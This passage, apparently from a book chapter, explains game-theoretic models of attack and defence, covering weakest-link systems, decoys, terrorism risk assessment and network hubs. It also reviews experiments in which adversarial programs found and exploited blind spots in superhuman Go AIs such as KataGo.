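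So far, losing any one target has meant losing everything. Many real systems have backups, so an attacker has to destroy several targets to cause a failure. *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2017) includes both kinds of system. The defender must hold several networks, some of which fail as soon as one target falls, while others survive as long as one target stands. The side that puts more effort into a target wins it, and both sides pay for the effort they use.

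The total number of targets then matters less than a measure called exposure. Each target in a network without backups adds 1 to exposure. A network of m targets that back each other up adds only 1/m in total, because the attacker has to beat all m while the defender can secretly pick one to guard. The defender gets a positive payoff only if D is greater than A times the exposure.

They illustrate this with three fragile networks of two targets each, which fail if either target is lost, and two networks with backups, which have five targets each and survive if any one target does. There are 16 targets in all, but the exposure is only 6 + 2/5 = 6.4. In equilibrium, the attacker strikes at most one network. If she does strike, she has about a 31% chance of choosing each fragile network and about a 3% chance of choosing each network with backups. She attacks a single target in a fragile network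 but all five in a network with backups.

Exposure can also replace n in the budget formula. If each of ten targets gets one backup that the attacker must also defeat, exposure falls from 10 to 5, and a 90% chance of holding takes 25 times the attacker's budget instead of 50. A second wall behind each target has the same effect if the attacker must commit forces to both walls at once. These figures exclude the cost of building the backups and hold only if no single attack can disable both a target and its backup. That may not be true of two servers with the same software flaw.

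*The Optimal Defense of Network Connectivity* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2015) applies this to communication and transport networks, where the attacker wins by cutting some points off from others. A junction whose loss alone would split the network adds 1 to the exposure, and a pair that would split it only if both were lost adds ½. In equilibrium, the attacker never strikes more than one such set of junctions.

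### Cheaper weapons

In the models above, the attacker has one kind of force, which she can buy in any amount. Arce and colleagues add a second kind that comes only in whole units but provides more force for the money. They have suicide attacks in mind, but note that the same structure fits aircraft carriers. The attacker can use either kind or both.

Suppose a unit of the cheaper weapon costs 8 and does the work of 12 units of ordinary force. An attacker who values success at 20 can buy two for 16 and spend the remaining 4 on ordinary force, so the most force she would send rises from 20 to 28. The defender would have to put 28 on every target to be certain of holding them all. If he values success at 100, his payoff falls from 40 to 16 with three targets and from 20 to zero with four.

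A cheaper weapon therefore works much like an increase in the value of a breach to the attacker, and the number of targets multiplies its effect. But in the equilibrium that Arce and colleagues construct, she still strikes at most one target. She doesn't always use the cheaper weapon, because a defender who knew the size of every attack could match it exactly. She uses it more often as its cost falls and as the two sides become more evenly matched.

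### Shared defences

A single defence can also work against several kinds of attack. Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn replace the n targets with n types of attack on one system, such as phishing and malware. The attacker has a separate budget for each type and needs only one success. The defender has several resources, and a table of weights gives each resource's strength against each type of attack.

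For each type of attack, we divide the attacker's budget by the average strength of the defence against it, then add these ratios to get α. The defender holds with probability 1 − α/2 if α is at most 1, and 1/(2α) if it is larger, so he divides his resources to make α as small as possible.

Suppose the attacker has 3 units for type 1 and 1 unit for type 2. The defender has 2 units of a specialist resource that works only against type 1, and 6 units of another resource. If the 6 units work only against type 2, α is 3/2 + 1/6, or about 1.67, and he holds 30% of the time. If they also work against type 1 at 80% strength, he does best by moving about half of them there. α then falls to about 1.01, and he holds 49% of the time with the same resources. An attacker who could also move her effort between the two types would lower this only to about 47%.

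Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn prove that the formula is exact for two types of attack with one specialist and one flexible resource. For more types, they prove an upper and a lower bound on the defender's chance. In a randomly generated case with five types, the bounds differed by less than 0.00000003 at every budget they tried. The formula may well hold in general, but they have not proved it.

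Flexible resources correct a bad division of effort, but each unit still works against only one type of attack at a time. A defence that covers every target at once reduces the n-fold cost. In their 2010 survey, Kovenock and Roberson call this an infrastructure investment and give a high-tech command centre as an example. It suits the weakest-link game because the best defence there already puts the same amount on every target. If a unit of protection for all ten targets costs as much as 3 ordinary units, then 3 replaces 10 in the formula, and a 90% chance of holding takes 15 times the attacker's budget instead of 50. If covering all ten costs no more than covering one, the number of targets no longer matters. A software update that every machine installs automatically comes close to this, if it protects them all equally well.

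### Relaxing the other assumptions

The basic formula treats all targets as equally exposed. If they differ, we can replace n with the total amount of defence needed to match one unit of attack at every target. Suppose nine of ten targets are so hard to reach that one unit of defence there stops ten units of attack. The total is then 9 × 0.1 + 1 = 1.9, and the defender needs 9.5 times the attacker's budget for a 90% chance of success. If nine targets are ordinary and the tenth needs ten units of defence for each unit of attack, the total is 19 and the multiple is 95. Unequal exposure can therefore help either side, and the number of targets alone may be a poor guide to the cost of defending them.

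The formula also assumes that a breach is final and total. Arce and colleagues contrast this with models in which the system keeps working at a lower level after an attack. With ten targets and equal budgets, a breach occurs 95% of the time. If repairs save four-fifths of what the defender would otherwise lose, his average loss falls from 95% of the total value to 19%. If each breach destroys only the target it hits, the game is ordinary General Lotto, in which a defender with an equal budget saves half the total value, however many targets there are. The n-fold penalty therefore applies only to damage that spreads to the whole system.

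In all these models, an attacker who fails loses only the effort she put into the attack. Whether adding a penalty for failure helps the defender depends on how he responds. Suppose there are four targets, and the defender values avoiding a breach at 100 while the attacker values achieving one at 20. Each unit of effort has a cost, and the side that puts more effort into a target wins it. Without a penalty, the attacker strikes 80% of the time and half of her strikes succeed, so the chance of a breach is 40%. The defender spends 40 on average and has an expected payoff of 20.

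Now suppose that every failed attack costs the attacker a further 20. If the defender kept to his old plan, her strongest attack would only break even and any weaker one would lose money, so a little more defence would stop the attacks. But if she stopped attacking, he would want to cut his defences to save money. In the new equilibrium, he leaves the targets undefended half the time and spends only 20 on average. She attacks as often as before, the chance of a breach rises to 60%, and his payoff is still 20. The penalty makes the targets safer only if he can commit to keeping up their defences after the attacks stop.

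## What changes when an opponent, not chance, picks the point that is tested?

The attacker in the last section had two advantages. The defender had to hold every target, and the attacker could choose which one to strike. Being able to choose the target matters even if a defence faces only one test. A test is random if chance picks the point that is tested, and chosen if an opponent does. Engineers have standard methods for random tests.

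Reliability is the probability that a system does its job for a given time. In a series system, every part must work. If the parts fail independently, the system's reliability is the product of theirs, so it can never exceed that of the worst part. Engineering notes from Auburn University give the example of a car's four tyres. If each has a 99.5% chance of surviving a 500-mile trip, the chance that all four survive is 0.995⁴, or about 98%. In a parallel system, one working part is enough. If three pumps fail independently and each works 90% of the time, all three are down only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), so the system works 99.9% of the time.

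Kovenock and Roberson treat series systems as weakest-link and parallel systems as best-shot. This is exact once we know which parts have failed. If a working part counts as 1 and a failed part as 0, a series system's state is the minimum of its parts' values and a parallel system's is the maximum. Before we know which parts have failed, we have only probabilities, and these multiply, so four tyres that each have a 99.5% chance of holding have a 98% chance of all holding.

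Both calculations assume that each part has a fixed chance of failing and that the failures are independent. This is reasonable for nails in the road, but a saboteur with a knife can choose the easiest tyre to reach or slash all four. If the three pumps share a power cable, a saboteur can stop them all by cutting it, and the 99.9% figure does not measure how likely that is.

### Ten components and one test

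Suppose a warehouse has ten outside doors. Nine of them each withstand 99% of attempts to force them open. The tenth has a bad lock and withstands 30%.

An intruder who picks a door at random fails 92.1% of the time, the average of the ten figures. A burglar who knows about the bad lock fails only 30% of the time. If the owner picks the door, perhaps to show an insurance inspector, it holds 99% of the time. If a storm tests all ten doors at once and they fail independently, the probability that they all hold is 0.99⁹ × 0.30, or about 27%.

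When only one of the ten doors is tested, the rule they follow depends on how that door is picked. If it is picked at random, the doors follow an averaging rule, which is summation divided by ten. If an opponent picks it, they follow the weakest-link rule, and if the owner picks it, they follow the best-shot rule. The table shows what happens when the doors change.

| Doors | Random test | Opponent chooses | Owner chooses | All ten tested |
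|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 99%, one at 30% | 92.1% | 30% | 99% | 27% |
| Nine at 99.9%, one at 30% | 92.9% | 30% | 99.9% | 30% |
| Nine at 99%, one at 60% | 95.1% | 60% | 99% | 55% |
| Nine at 99.9%, one at 25% | 92.4% | 25% | 99.9% | 25% |

In the second row, the nine good doors fail only a tenth as often as before, but this makes no difference to a burglar who knows about the weak one. In the third row, a better lock on the weak door doubles the chance of keeping her out. The last row is the most worrying for anyone who checks security by sampling, because random tests would show a slight improvement on the first row even though the burglar's chance of getting in has risen from 70% to 75%.

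Who picks the door matters only because some doors hold more often than others. If all ten held 92.1% of the time, a door put to a single test would hold that often no matter who picked it.

### Finding the weak point

A real burglar may not know which lock is bad. If she finds out with probability q and otherwise picks a door at random, the warehouse holds with probability

q × 30% + (1 − q) × 92.1%

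With q = 0.5, this is about 61%. The weak door carries 55% of the weight in the average and each of the others carries 5%, so an extra percentage point on the weak door raises the average eleven times as much as one on any other door. Even with q = 0.1, it raises the average about twice as much. This is a case of Hirshleifer's ranked weights, and the opponent's knowledge determines how close the system is to the weakest-link rule. *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) presents a related model, in which a government divides its defences but cannot assume that attackers are fully strategic.

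Repeated attempts can take the place of knowledge. A burglar who knows nothing about the locks but can try five different doors gets in about 38% of the time, about as often as one who tries a single door with q = 0.5. If she can try all ten, she gets in 73% of the time whatever she knows.

Knowing which lock is bad still saves the burglar effort. Azaiez and Bier (2004), in *Optimal Resource Allocation for Security in Reliability Systems*, derive the cheapest order of attack from earlier results on the cheapest order for inspecting a machine's parts. When one failure brings down the system, the attacker should start with the component with the lowest ratio of attack cost to chance of success. If each attempt on a door costs 1, the ratio is about 1.4 for the bad lock and 100 for each of the others. If the burglar continues until she gets in or runs out of doors, she makes 3.6 attempts on average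 when she starts with the bad lock and 6.6 when she tries the doors in random order. She should therefore be willing to pay up to the cost of three attempts to find out which lock is bad.

An attacker who has to break every component, such as all of a hospital's backup generators, should start with the one that has the lowest ratio of attack cost to chance of surviving the attack. When all attacks cost the same, this is the strongest component. If that attack fails, she knows the plan has failed before spending anything on the others.

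Azaiez and Bier then suppose that the defender wants to make even the cheapest attack as expensive as possible. The defender should spend first on the component that most attracts the attacker until it is no more attractive than the next, then on both together, and so on. If each unit spent on a door adds 1 to the cost of attacking it, the first 69 units should all go to the bad lock. When the components are backups for one another, the same rule puts the first money into the strongest one, which seems perverse if the aim is to keep at least one working. This happens because the model uses the attacker's costs to measure deterrence and assumes that defences make attempts more expensive but no less likely to succeed. Azaiez and Bier acknowledge that this suits some threats poorly, such as computer attacks that cost almost nothing.

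### Secrecy and decoys

The owner can also make the weak door harder to find. Starting from q = 0.5, halving q raises the chance that the warehouse holds from 61% to 77%, and improving the weak door's lock from 30% to 60% raises it to 78%. The two measures work about equally well while the weak door stays secret. If the secret gets out, the chance of holding is 30% with the old lock and 60% with the better one.

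Spending money to protect a weak point may reveal to an opponent that it is weak. The political scientist Robert Powell studied this problem in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (2007) and found that if the more vulnerable sites are no easier to improve than the others, a defender does best to divide his resources the same way whether or not a particular site is unusually vulnerable.

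Decoys are another way to hide a weak point. If the owner makes the four good doors look as weak as the bad one, a burglar picks the weak one a fifth of the time, and the warehouse holds 85% of the time instead of 30%. If the burglar sees through each decoy half the time, it holds about 72% of the time. Peng, Levitin and colleagues (2010), in *Defending simple series and parallel systems with imperfect false targets*, analyse how a defender should divide resources between such decoys and protection for the real components. Computer security teams use "honey pots", machines that appear to hold valuable information and waste an intruder's time.

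### Shifting to softer targets

When defenders strengthen one target, attackers may move to another. Brandt and Sandler (2010) found that as governments and armed forces defended their own buildings better, terrorists attacked businesses and private individuals more often.

Powell examined how to divide a budget against such an attacker in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (2007). In his basic model, the defender should make the attacker's best option as poor as possible. For example, three sites might be worth 100, 60 and 30 to her. An attack on an undefended site always succeeds, and each unit of defence lowers the chance of success there by ten percentage points. The first four units should go to the first site, lowering the average value of an attack there to 60. Further units should be split between the first two sites so that they stay equally attractive.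 After 12 units, an attack on any of the three sites is worth 30, and only then should the third site get any defence. If the defender spread the 12 units evenly, she could still choose an attack worth 60.

This assumes that the defender knows what the attacker wants. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) describes a model, which Bier built with Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson, in which the defender knows only how likely the attacker is to have various preferences. The attacker sees the defences and strikes the target whose value to her, multiplied by her chance of success, is highest.

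When an opponent chooses where to attack, a target can be too secure. Suppose a defender would lose 40 from a successful attack on a small target and 100 from a successful attack on a large one, and that attacks on the large target succeed half the time. The attacker values the large target at between zero and four times as much as the small one, with every ratio equally likely.

| Chance that an attack on the small target succeeds | Chance that she attacks it | Defender's average loss |
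|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 47.7 |
| 60% | 30% | 42.2 |
| 100% | 50% | 45.0 |

If an attack on the small target has a 60% chance of success, cutting that chance to 10% makes the defender worse off, even if the improvement is free, because the attacker then switches to the large target. Against a random threat, such as an earthquake, the improvement could only help.

Leaving a less valuable target undefended can also be right. Bier contrasts this with American security grants in the early 2000s, when Congress guaranteed every state 0.75% of the total. An official from a rural county in Washington State said the county was getting equipment that it would not use and that should have gone to Seattle.

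Bier finds that once there are enough similar targets, a single defender should protect none of them. Suppose a successful attack costs the defender 100, and protecting a target costs 1 and cuts the attacker's chance of success there from 100% to 50%. Protecting every target saves 50 on average, so it is not worth doing with more than 50 targets. The defender can instead concentrate on the few targets that the attacker most wants, or make attacks less appealing in general through better intelligence, the threat of retaliation or rewards for peace. He can leave targets unprotected because, unlike the defender in the last section, he can accept the loss of one.

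Kovenock and Roberson criticize Powell's and Bier's models for fixing the number of attacks in advance, usually at one. This assumption matters little in Kovenock and Roberson's own weakest-link model, where the attacker strikes at most one target anyway, but it would matter more in Clark and Konrad's, where she attacks every front.

### Too much security or too little

Shifting also changes the incentives of people who each protect only their own property. The groups in earlier sections tended to contribute too little because others shared the benefit. When better protection sends the attacker next door, it puts the neighbours at greater risk, and each owner has a reason to spend too much. Bier imagines an expensive technology that makes buildings of more than 100 storeys invulnerable. If terrorists then attack buildings of 99 storeys, the owners of the tallest buildings gain but society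 gains almost nothing. She suggests that insurance companies could limit this overspending, since they cover many buildings and lose money wherever an attack happens.

de Witte, Frasca and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting shared information in networks*, find both problems in one model. People in a network hold confidential documents and pass copies to their contacts with some probability. A hacker then attacks one person and, if she succeeds, takes every document that person holds. When she picks her victim at random, people always invest less in security than would be best for the group, because they ignore the harm to others whose documents they hold. When she picks the most rewarding victim, the result depends on how much they share. With little sharing, they invest too much, since each is mainly trying to send the hacker elsewhere. With a lot of sharing, each person's documents are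 in many other people's hands, and they again invest too little.

These results depend on the attacker seeing the defences. Bier shows that in her model the defender does at least as well by publishing defence plans as by hiding them. An attacker who cannot see the defences will still work out what a sensible defender would do, so the defender gains nothing by hiding that plan. Publishing it lets the defender steer the attacker towards less damaging targets or deter an attack altogether.

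Bier still thinks secrecy is sometimes better. Her model assumes that defence comes in any amount and that the first unit does the most good. But air marshals, the armed guards who travel on some passenger flights, come only in whole numbers. One marshal covering ten flights, like the guard with two gates to watch, does best to pick a flight at random and keep the choice secret. Some hackers also prefer well-defended systems for the prestige of breaking in, so announcing strong defences would attract them.

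### Risk estimates that treat attackers as chance

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted methods that engineers had developed for nuclear accidents. A common formula multiplies threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that it succeeds) and consequence (the damage if it does). Bier, Cox and Azaiez (2009), in *Game Theoretic Risk Analysis of Security Threats*, point out that multiplying the average values can badly understate the risk if attackers prefer vulnerable targets. In the warehouse, an analyst who averages across the doors will put the chance that a burglary attempt succeeds at 7.9%, but a burglar who knows the locks would get in 70% of the time.

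They also warn that such methods overstate the value of improvements. Suppose the warehouse has two bad locks, and burglars have always used the one on the east side. An analyst who assumes they will keep doing so predicts that a new lock there will raise the warehouse's chance of holding from 30% to 99%. But burglars who know about the other bad lock will use that one instead, and the chance will stay at 30%. Bier, Cox and Azaiez give a similar example, where post offices install equipment to sterilize mail against anthrax and the attackers switch to a private courier.

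Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, also consider what attackers learn before they act. In one example, an attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either plan would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can concentrate on one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or cover both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. Given these figures, the attacker should choose B, so the defender should concentrate on B.

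If the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, she uses it when it would, which happens 60% of the time, and otherwise tries A. Concentrating on B then saves an average of 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, while covering both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. The defender should therefore switch to covering both, even though he himself will never learn whether B would work.

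Brown and Cox's own numbers don't support their further claim that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, because she will then sometimes decide not to attack. She gives up only attacks that would have failed. Before any defences reduce the damage, she succeeds 72% of the time whether she can research both plans or only B, compared with 60% when she can do no research.

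Past attacks can be an equally poor guide. Brown and Cox describe a hypothetical record of attacks in which some attackers are elite and others ordinary, and the defender cannot tell them apart.

| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

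Type B works better for both groups, and type A looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because the elite attackers mostly chose it. The defender sees only that row, so he concludes that A is the greater danger. If he strengthens his defences against A and the attackers switch to B, each group will succeed about twice as often as before.

Brown and Cox were responding to Ezell and colleagues, who held that probabilities always depend on what we currently know, for terrorism as for natural hazards. Ezell and colleagues have a point, since a defender can act only on what he knows. Brown and Cox's first example is itself an ordinary probability calculation that includes the attacker's research. The example is a criticism of analysts who leave that research out, and Brown and Cox accept that it can be modeled. When the defender doesn't know what the attacker could find out, they recommend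 choosing the plan with the smallest expected loss in the worst plausible case.

Bier, Cox and Azaiez note that many game theory models assume both sides can calculate unrealistically well, and that people in experiments often depart from the theory's predictions. They favour a simpler approach in which the defender moves first, choosing the defence that leaves the defender best off once the attacker has made the best response to it. The attacker still has a choice, but the analysis doesn't require long chains of guesses about what each side believes the other believes.

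### Hubs in a network

The difference between random and chosen tests also appears in networks. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, compared two computer-generated networks, each with 10,000 nodes (points) and 20,000 links. In one, the links were placed at random, so most nodes had about the same number. In the other, a scale-free network, new nodes were more likely to link to nodes that already had many links, which produced a few hubs with very many links and many nodes with only a few.

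Removing 5% of the nodes at random from the scale-free network left the average distance between the remaining nodes unchanged, because most of the lost nodes had few links. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled that distance. In the more even network, choosing nodes at random or by their number of links made no substantial difference, because the nodes had similar numbers of links. The even network fell apart after losing about 28% of its nodes. The scale-free network fell apart after losing about 18% in a targeted attack, but under random failures it shrank slowly and never broke up suddenly.

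Albert and colleagues then ran the same test on a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes. Randomly removing up to 2.5% of the nodes had no effect on the average distance, but removing the 2.5% with the most links more than tripled it. The network broke apart once about 3% had been removed this way, and a sample of 325,729 web pages broke apart at 6.7%. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a later review, reports that food webs break up after losing about 95% of their species at random, but only about 20% when the most connected species go first.

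In *The "Robust Yet Fragile" Nature of the Internet*, Doyle and colleagues (2005) objected that the number of links a node has does not show what it does in the network. A router, the device that passes on internet traffic, can handle many slow connections or a few fast ones. Engineers therefore tend to put routers with many links at the edge, where they serve local customers, and fast routers with few links at the core. Destroying a router with many links would cut off its own customers but leave the rest of the network working. Two networks with identical link counts can respond very differently to the same attack. Doyle and colleagues saw greater dangers in the internet's protocols, the shared rules its machines use to exchange data, which an attacker can abuse without destroying anything.

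The objection does not overturn the simulations. Albert and colleagues mapped connections between whole networks, such as those of internet providers, while Doyle and colleagues focused mainly on individual routers. But a provider's network contains many machines in many places, so a single strike would be far from enough to remove one of the map's hubs. The simulations show how much an attacker could gain by choosing which nodes to remove, but not that she could remove them or that they are the internet's weakest points.

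## Do people and trained AI systems behave as the models predict?

In the attack-and-defence models, both sides calculate without error. Kovenock and colleagues tested these models in a laboratory with 96 undergraduates at Purdue University. Each round paired a defender, who had to hold all four targets, with an attacker, who needed only one. For half of the students, a ratio-form contest decided each target. For the other half, the higher effort won, with ties going to the defender.

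Both players divided tokens among the four targets without seeing each other's choices, and lost whatever they spent. Holding all four was worth 200 tokens to the defender. A breach was worth 40 tokens to the attacker in half of the rounds and 80 in the rest. Every student played 40 rounds, 20 in each role, with a new random pairing each round. The instructions used neutral words, such as "box" for a target.

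### How many targets the attackers struck

The table compares the number of targets the attackers struck with the theory's predictions.

| Contest and value of a breach | No target | One | Two or three | All four | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio form, 40 | 10% | 44% | 22% | 24% | Always all four |
| Ratio form, 80 | 5% | 46% | 17% | 32% | Always all four |
| Higher effort wins, 40 | 28% | 61% | 5% | 6% | One 80% of the time, otherwise none |
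| Higher effort wins, 80 | 11% | 70% | 7% | 12% | Always one |

These figures come from the 2018 version of the paper. In the abstract of a 2010 version, Kovenock and colleagues wrote that attackers struck a single target more than 80% of the time when the higher effort won, and almost 45% of the time in the ratio form. In the later tables, attackers struck exactly one target in about two thirds of rounds when the higher effort won and in 45% of rounds in the ratio form. The tables support the 80% figure only if we also include rounds with no attack, which raises the shares to 85% and a little over half.

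The tables also appear to count allocations of less than one token as zero. If every positive amount counts, attackers in the higher-effort contest attacked an average of 1.6 targets when a breach was worth 40 and 2 when it was worth 80. Even an allocation of less than one token would capture an unguarded target.

The contest formula changed how people attacked, but much less than the theory predicts. In the ratio form, about half of the attacks concentrated on one target, contrary to that prediction. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that people find it natural to concentrate on only as many targets as they need to win, which here is one. That habit would also produce roughly the predicted play when the higher effort wins, so the better fit in that case is weak evidence that the students had worked out the equilibrium.

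They also had little reason to work it out. Suppose a breach is worth 40 tokens and the defender puts 16.1 on each target, as he should in the ratio form. An attacker who puts 3.2 tokens on each of the four targets gets an average payoff of 7.8. If she attacks only one, her best choice is to spend about 9.3 tokens, which gives her an average payoff of 5.3, so the mistake costs her about 2.5 tokens. The experimenters paid each student for four randomly chosen rounds out of 40, at 26 tokens to the dollar, so the mistake cost her an average of about one cent per round.

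The observed payoffs only partly support the claim that attackers made a mistake by concentrating on one target. Kovenock and colleagues matched the attackers' choices against randomly drawn defenders from the same condition. When a breach was worth 40 tokens, attackers who struck all four targets earned 6.7 tokens and those who struck one earned 3.8, excluding attackers who spent more than twice the predicted amount. With those attackers included, the figures were 3.1 and 2.8.

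### Defenders and overspending

Defenders came closer to the theory, at least in how many targets they covered. When a breach was worth 80 to the attacker and the higher effort won, the model predicts that a defender will give up on all four targets 37.5% of the time and cover all four otherwise. The students gave up on all four 30% of the time, covered all four 62% of the time, and rarely made the mistake of covering only some.

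Each cell in the next table gives the predicted figure, then the observed one. Spending is in tokens per target.

| Contest and value of a breach | Defender covers all four | Attacker's spending | Defender's spending | Chance of a breach | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio form, 40 | 100% / 92% | 3.2 / 4.4 | 16.1 / 19.4 | 52% / 51% | 32.2 / 20.6 |
| Ratio form, 80 | 83% / 84% | 5.3 / 7.8 | 13.1 / 19.3 | 74% / 68% | 0 / −14.1 |
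| Higher effort wins, 40 | 100% / 87% | 4.0 / 4.4 | 20.0 / 24.4 | 40% / 33% | 40.0 / 36.2 |
| Higher effort wins, 80 | 62.5% / 62% | 6.3 / 7.7 | 15.6 / 15.8 | 69% / 68% | 0 / 1.7 |

Both sides spent more than predicted in nearly every case, but their extra efforts largely cancelled out, so the chance of a breach stayed fairly close to the prediction. Overspending was greatest in the ratio form when the attacker's prize was 80. Both sides spent almost 50% more than predicted, and defenders lost 14 tokens a round when they could have broken even by surrendering every time. The theory also predicted that defenders would spend less per target when the attacker's prize doubled from 40 to 80. They did so when the higher effort won, but hardly changed their spending in the ratio form.

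Overspending is common in contest experiments. Kovenock and colleagues list several explanations from earlier work, including mistakes, misjudged odds, impulsiveness, concern about how the other player does and enjoyment of winning for its own sake. They did not design their own experiment to tell these apart.

They also suggest that a lull in terrorist attacks, or a target that nobody has struck, may be weak evidence of how strong the attacker is. In the higher-effort contest, attackers usually left at least three of the four targets alone even though they had tokens to spare. Periods of intense terrorism may therefore be rare for reasons other than a lack of resources to attack everything at once, which is one common explanation.

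All four targets in the experiment were identical, so the attacker had no weak target to look for. The game of Go provides much better evidence on what happens when there is a weak target.

### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, which came out in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it in 2022. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, then searches ahead before each move. Programmers measure this search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines. With 4,096 visits per move, the 2022 version was already much stronger than the best human players.

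The Go program KataGo learned by playing against itself. An idealized version of this training provably ends in a Nash equilibrium, and in a game like Go no opponent can exploit a player who follows one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested how far the real program fell short of that ideal by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its internal weights. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

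The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too early, when the scoring rules gave the adversary more points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The same adversary lost all 1,000 games once the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while a move could still change the result.

They then trained another adversary against the repaired program, using about 14% of KataGo's computing power. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won 97% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

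The adversary beat KataGo, a program that no human could match in an ordinary game, but lost to human amateurs. Overall strength therefore could not predict the result. KataGo's performance depended on whether its opponent could reach positions that KataGo misjudged.

Humans can learn this trick too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional would almost never lose with that lead. Other people used the trick to beat several other leading programs.

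The adversary did much worse against unfamiliar programs, winning 6% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Both programs had the same weakness, but the adversary kept predicting their moves as if it were playing KataGo, whereas humans could adjust.

Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing KataGo for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the flaw. Much like random tests of the warehouse doors, ordinary games kept confirming that the program was strong on average but almost never exposed the flaw.

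### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began to start 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions where an opponent was setting up the ring attack. By May 2023, the old adversary had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new versions, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slight variation of the same attack.

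Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three kinds of defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They considered Go an easy setting for a defence to succeed in, because the program played far above human level, the rules allowed few kinds of attack, and a novice could learn to avoid the ring.

KataGo's developer built the first defence, which had more training behind it. By December 2023, KataGo never lost to the original adversary. A retrained adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and, according to the team's summary, *Beyond the Board*, 27% at 65,536 visits. Another adversary exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and later loses far more. The developer added both attacks to the training positions, but a new ring attack beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

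For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the current adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The defender usually learned to beat every adversary it had played, but the last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. They also trained a new adversary without the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The training had made KataGo harder to attack when it could search more before each move.

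The third defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo's developer had suspected that its network evaluated groups of stones by a local method that failed on large rings. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, and a ring attack beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes this program as "just shy of superhuman" at 32,768 visits, so this result is weaker evidence about superhuman play than the KataGo results.

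| Program | Visits per move | Best attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after the nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows involve different adversaries with different amounts of training, so the rise from 47% to 65% does not mean KataGo became weaker during 2023. The newest version listed is also more than two years old, so we can't infer from these win rates how the current program would do.

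Protecting the program against an attack it had already met took little computing power. In the arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them. But the attacker needed only one unrepaired opening, as in the weakest-link models. A slight change to the ring gave the program a new problem, even when a human would see the same trick.

### Newer results from other games

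Tseng and colleagues suggested that a program might become more robust if it trained against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of this idea in a different two-player game. Programs trained this way were mostly harder to exploit than one trained without an opponent population. But an adversary trained against any of them eventually won more than half its games, so none was close to a Nash equilibrium.

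*VGC-Bench* (2025) found an even larger gap in competitive Pokémon, where players choose teams of creatures to fight each other. Adversaries trained against each of four programs won about 100% of their games. The best program won all five games against an intermediate human player, two of five against an advanced one, and some against an expert who had qualified for the world championships. Unlike KataGo, these programs were not superhuman, so their weaknesses are less surprising.

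The results are more encouraging for Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), adversaries earned about one unit per round against an early version of Solly and steadily less as it practised against itself. However, a failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because these adversaries used small networks and a better one might find a way to win. KataGo also looked safe until somebody trained an opponent to beat it.

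Finding weak points may also be getting easier. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that searches for situations an AI player handles badly, without first training an opponent.

### Opponents who can learn

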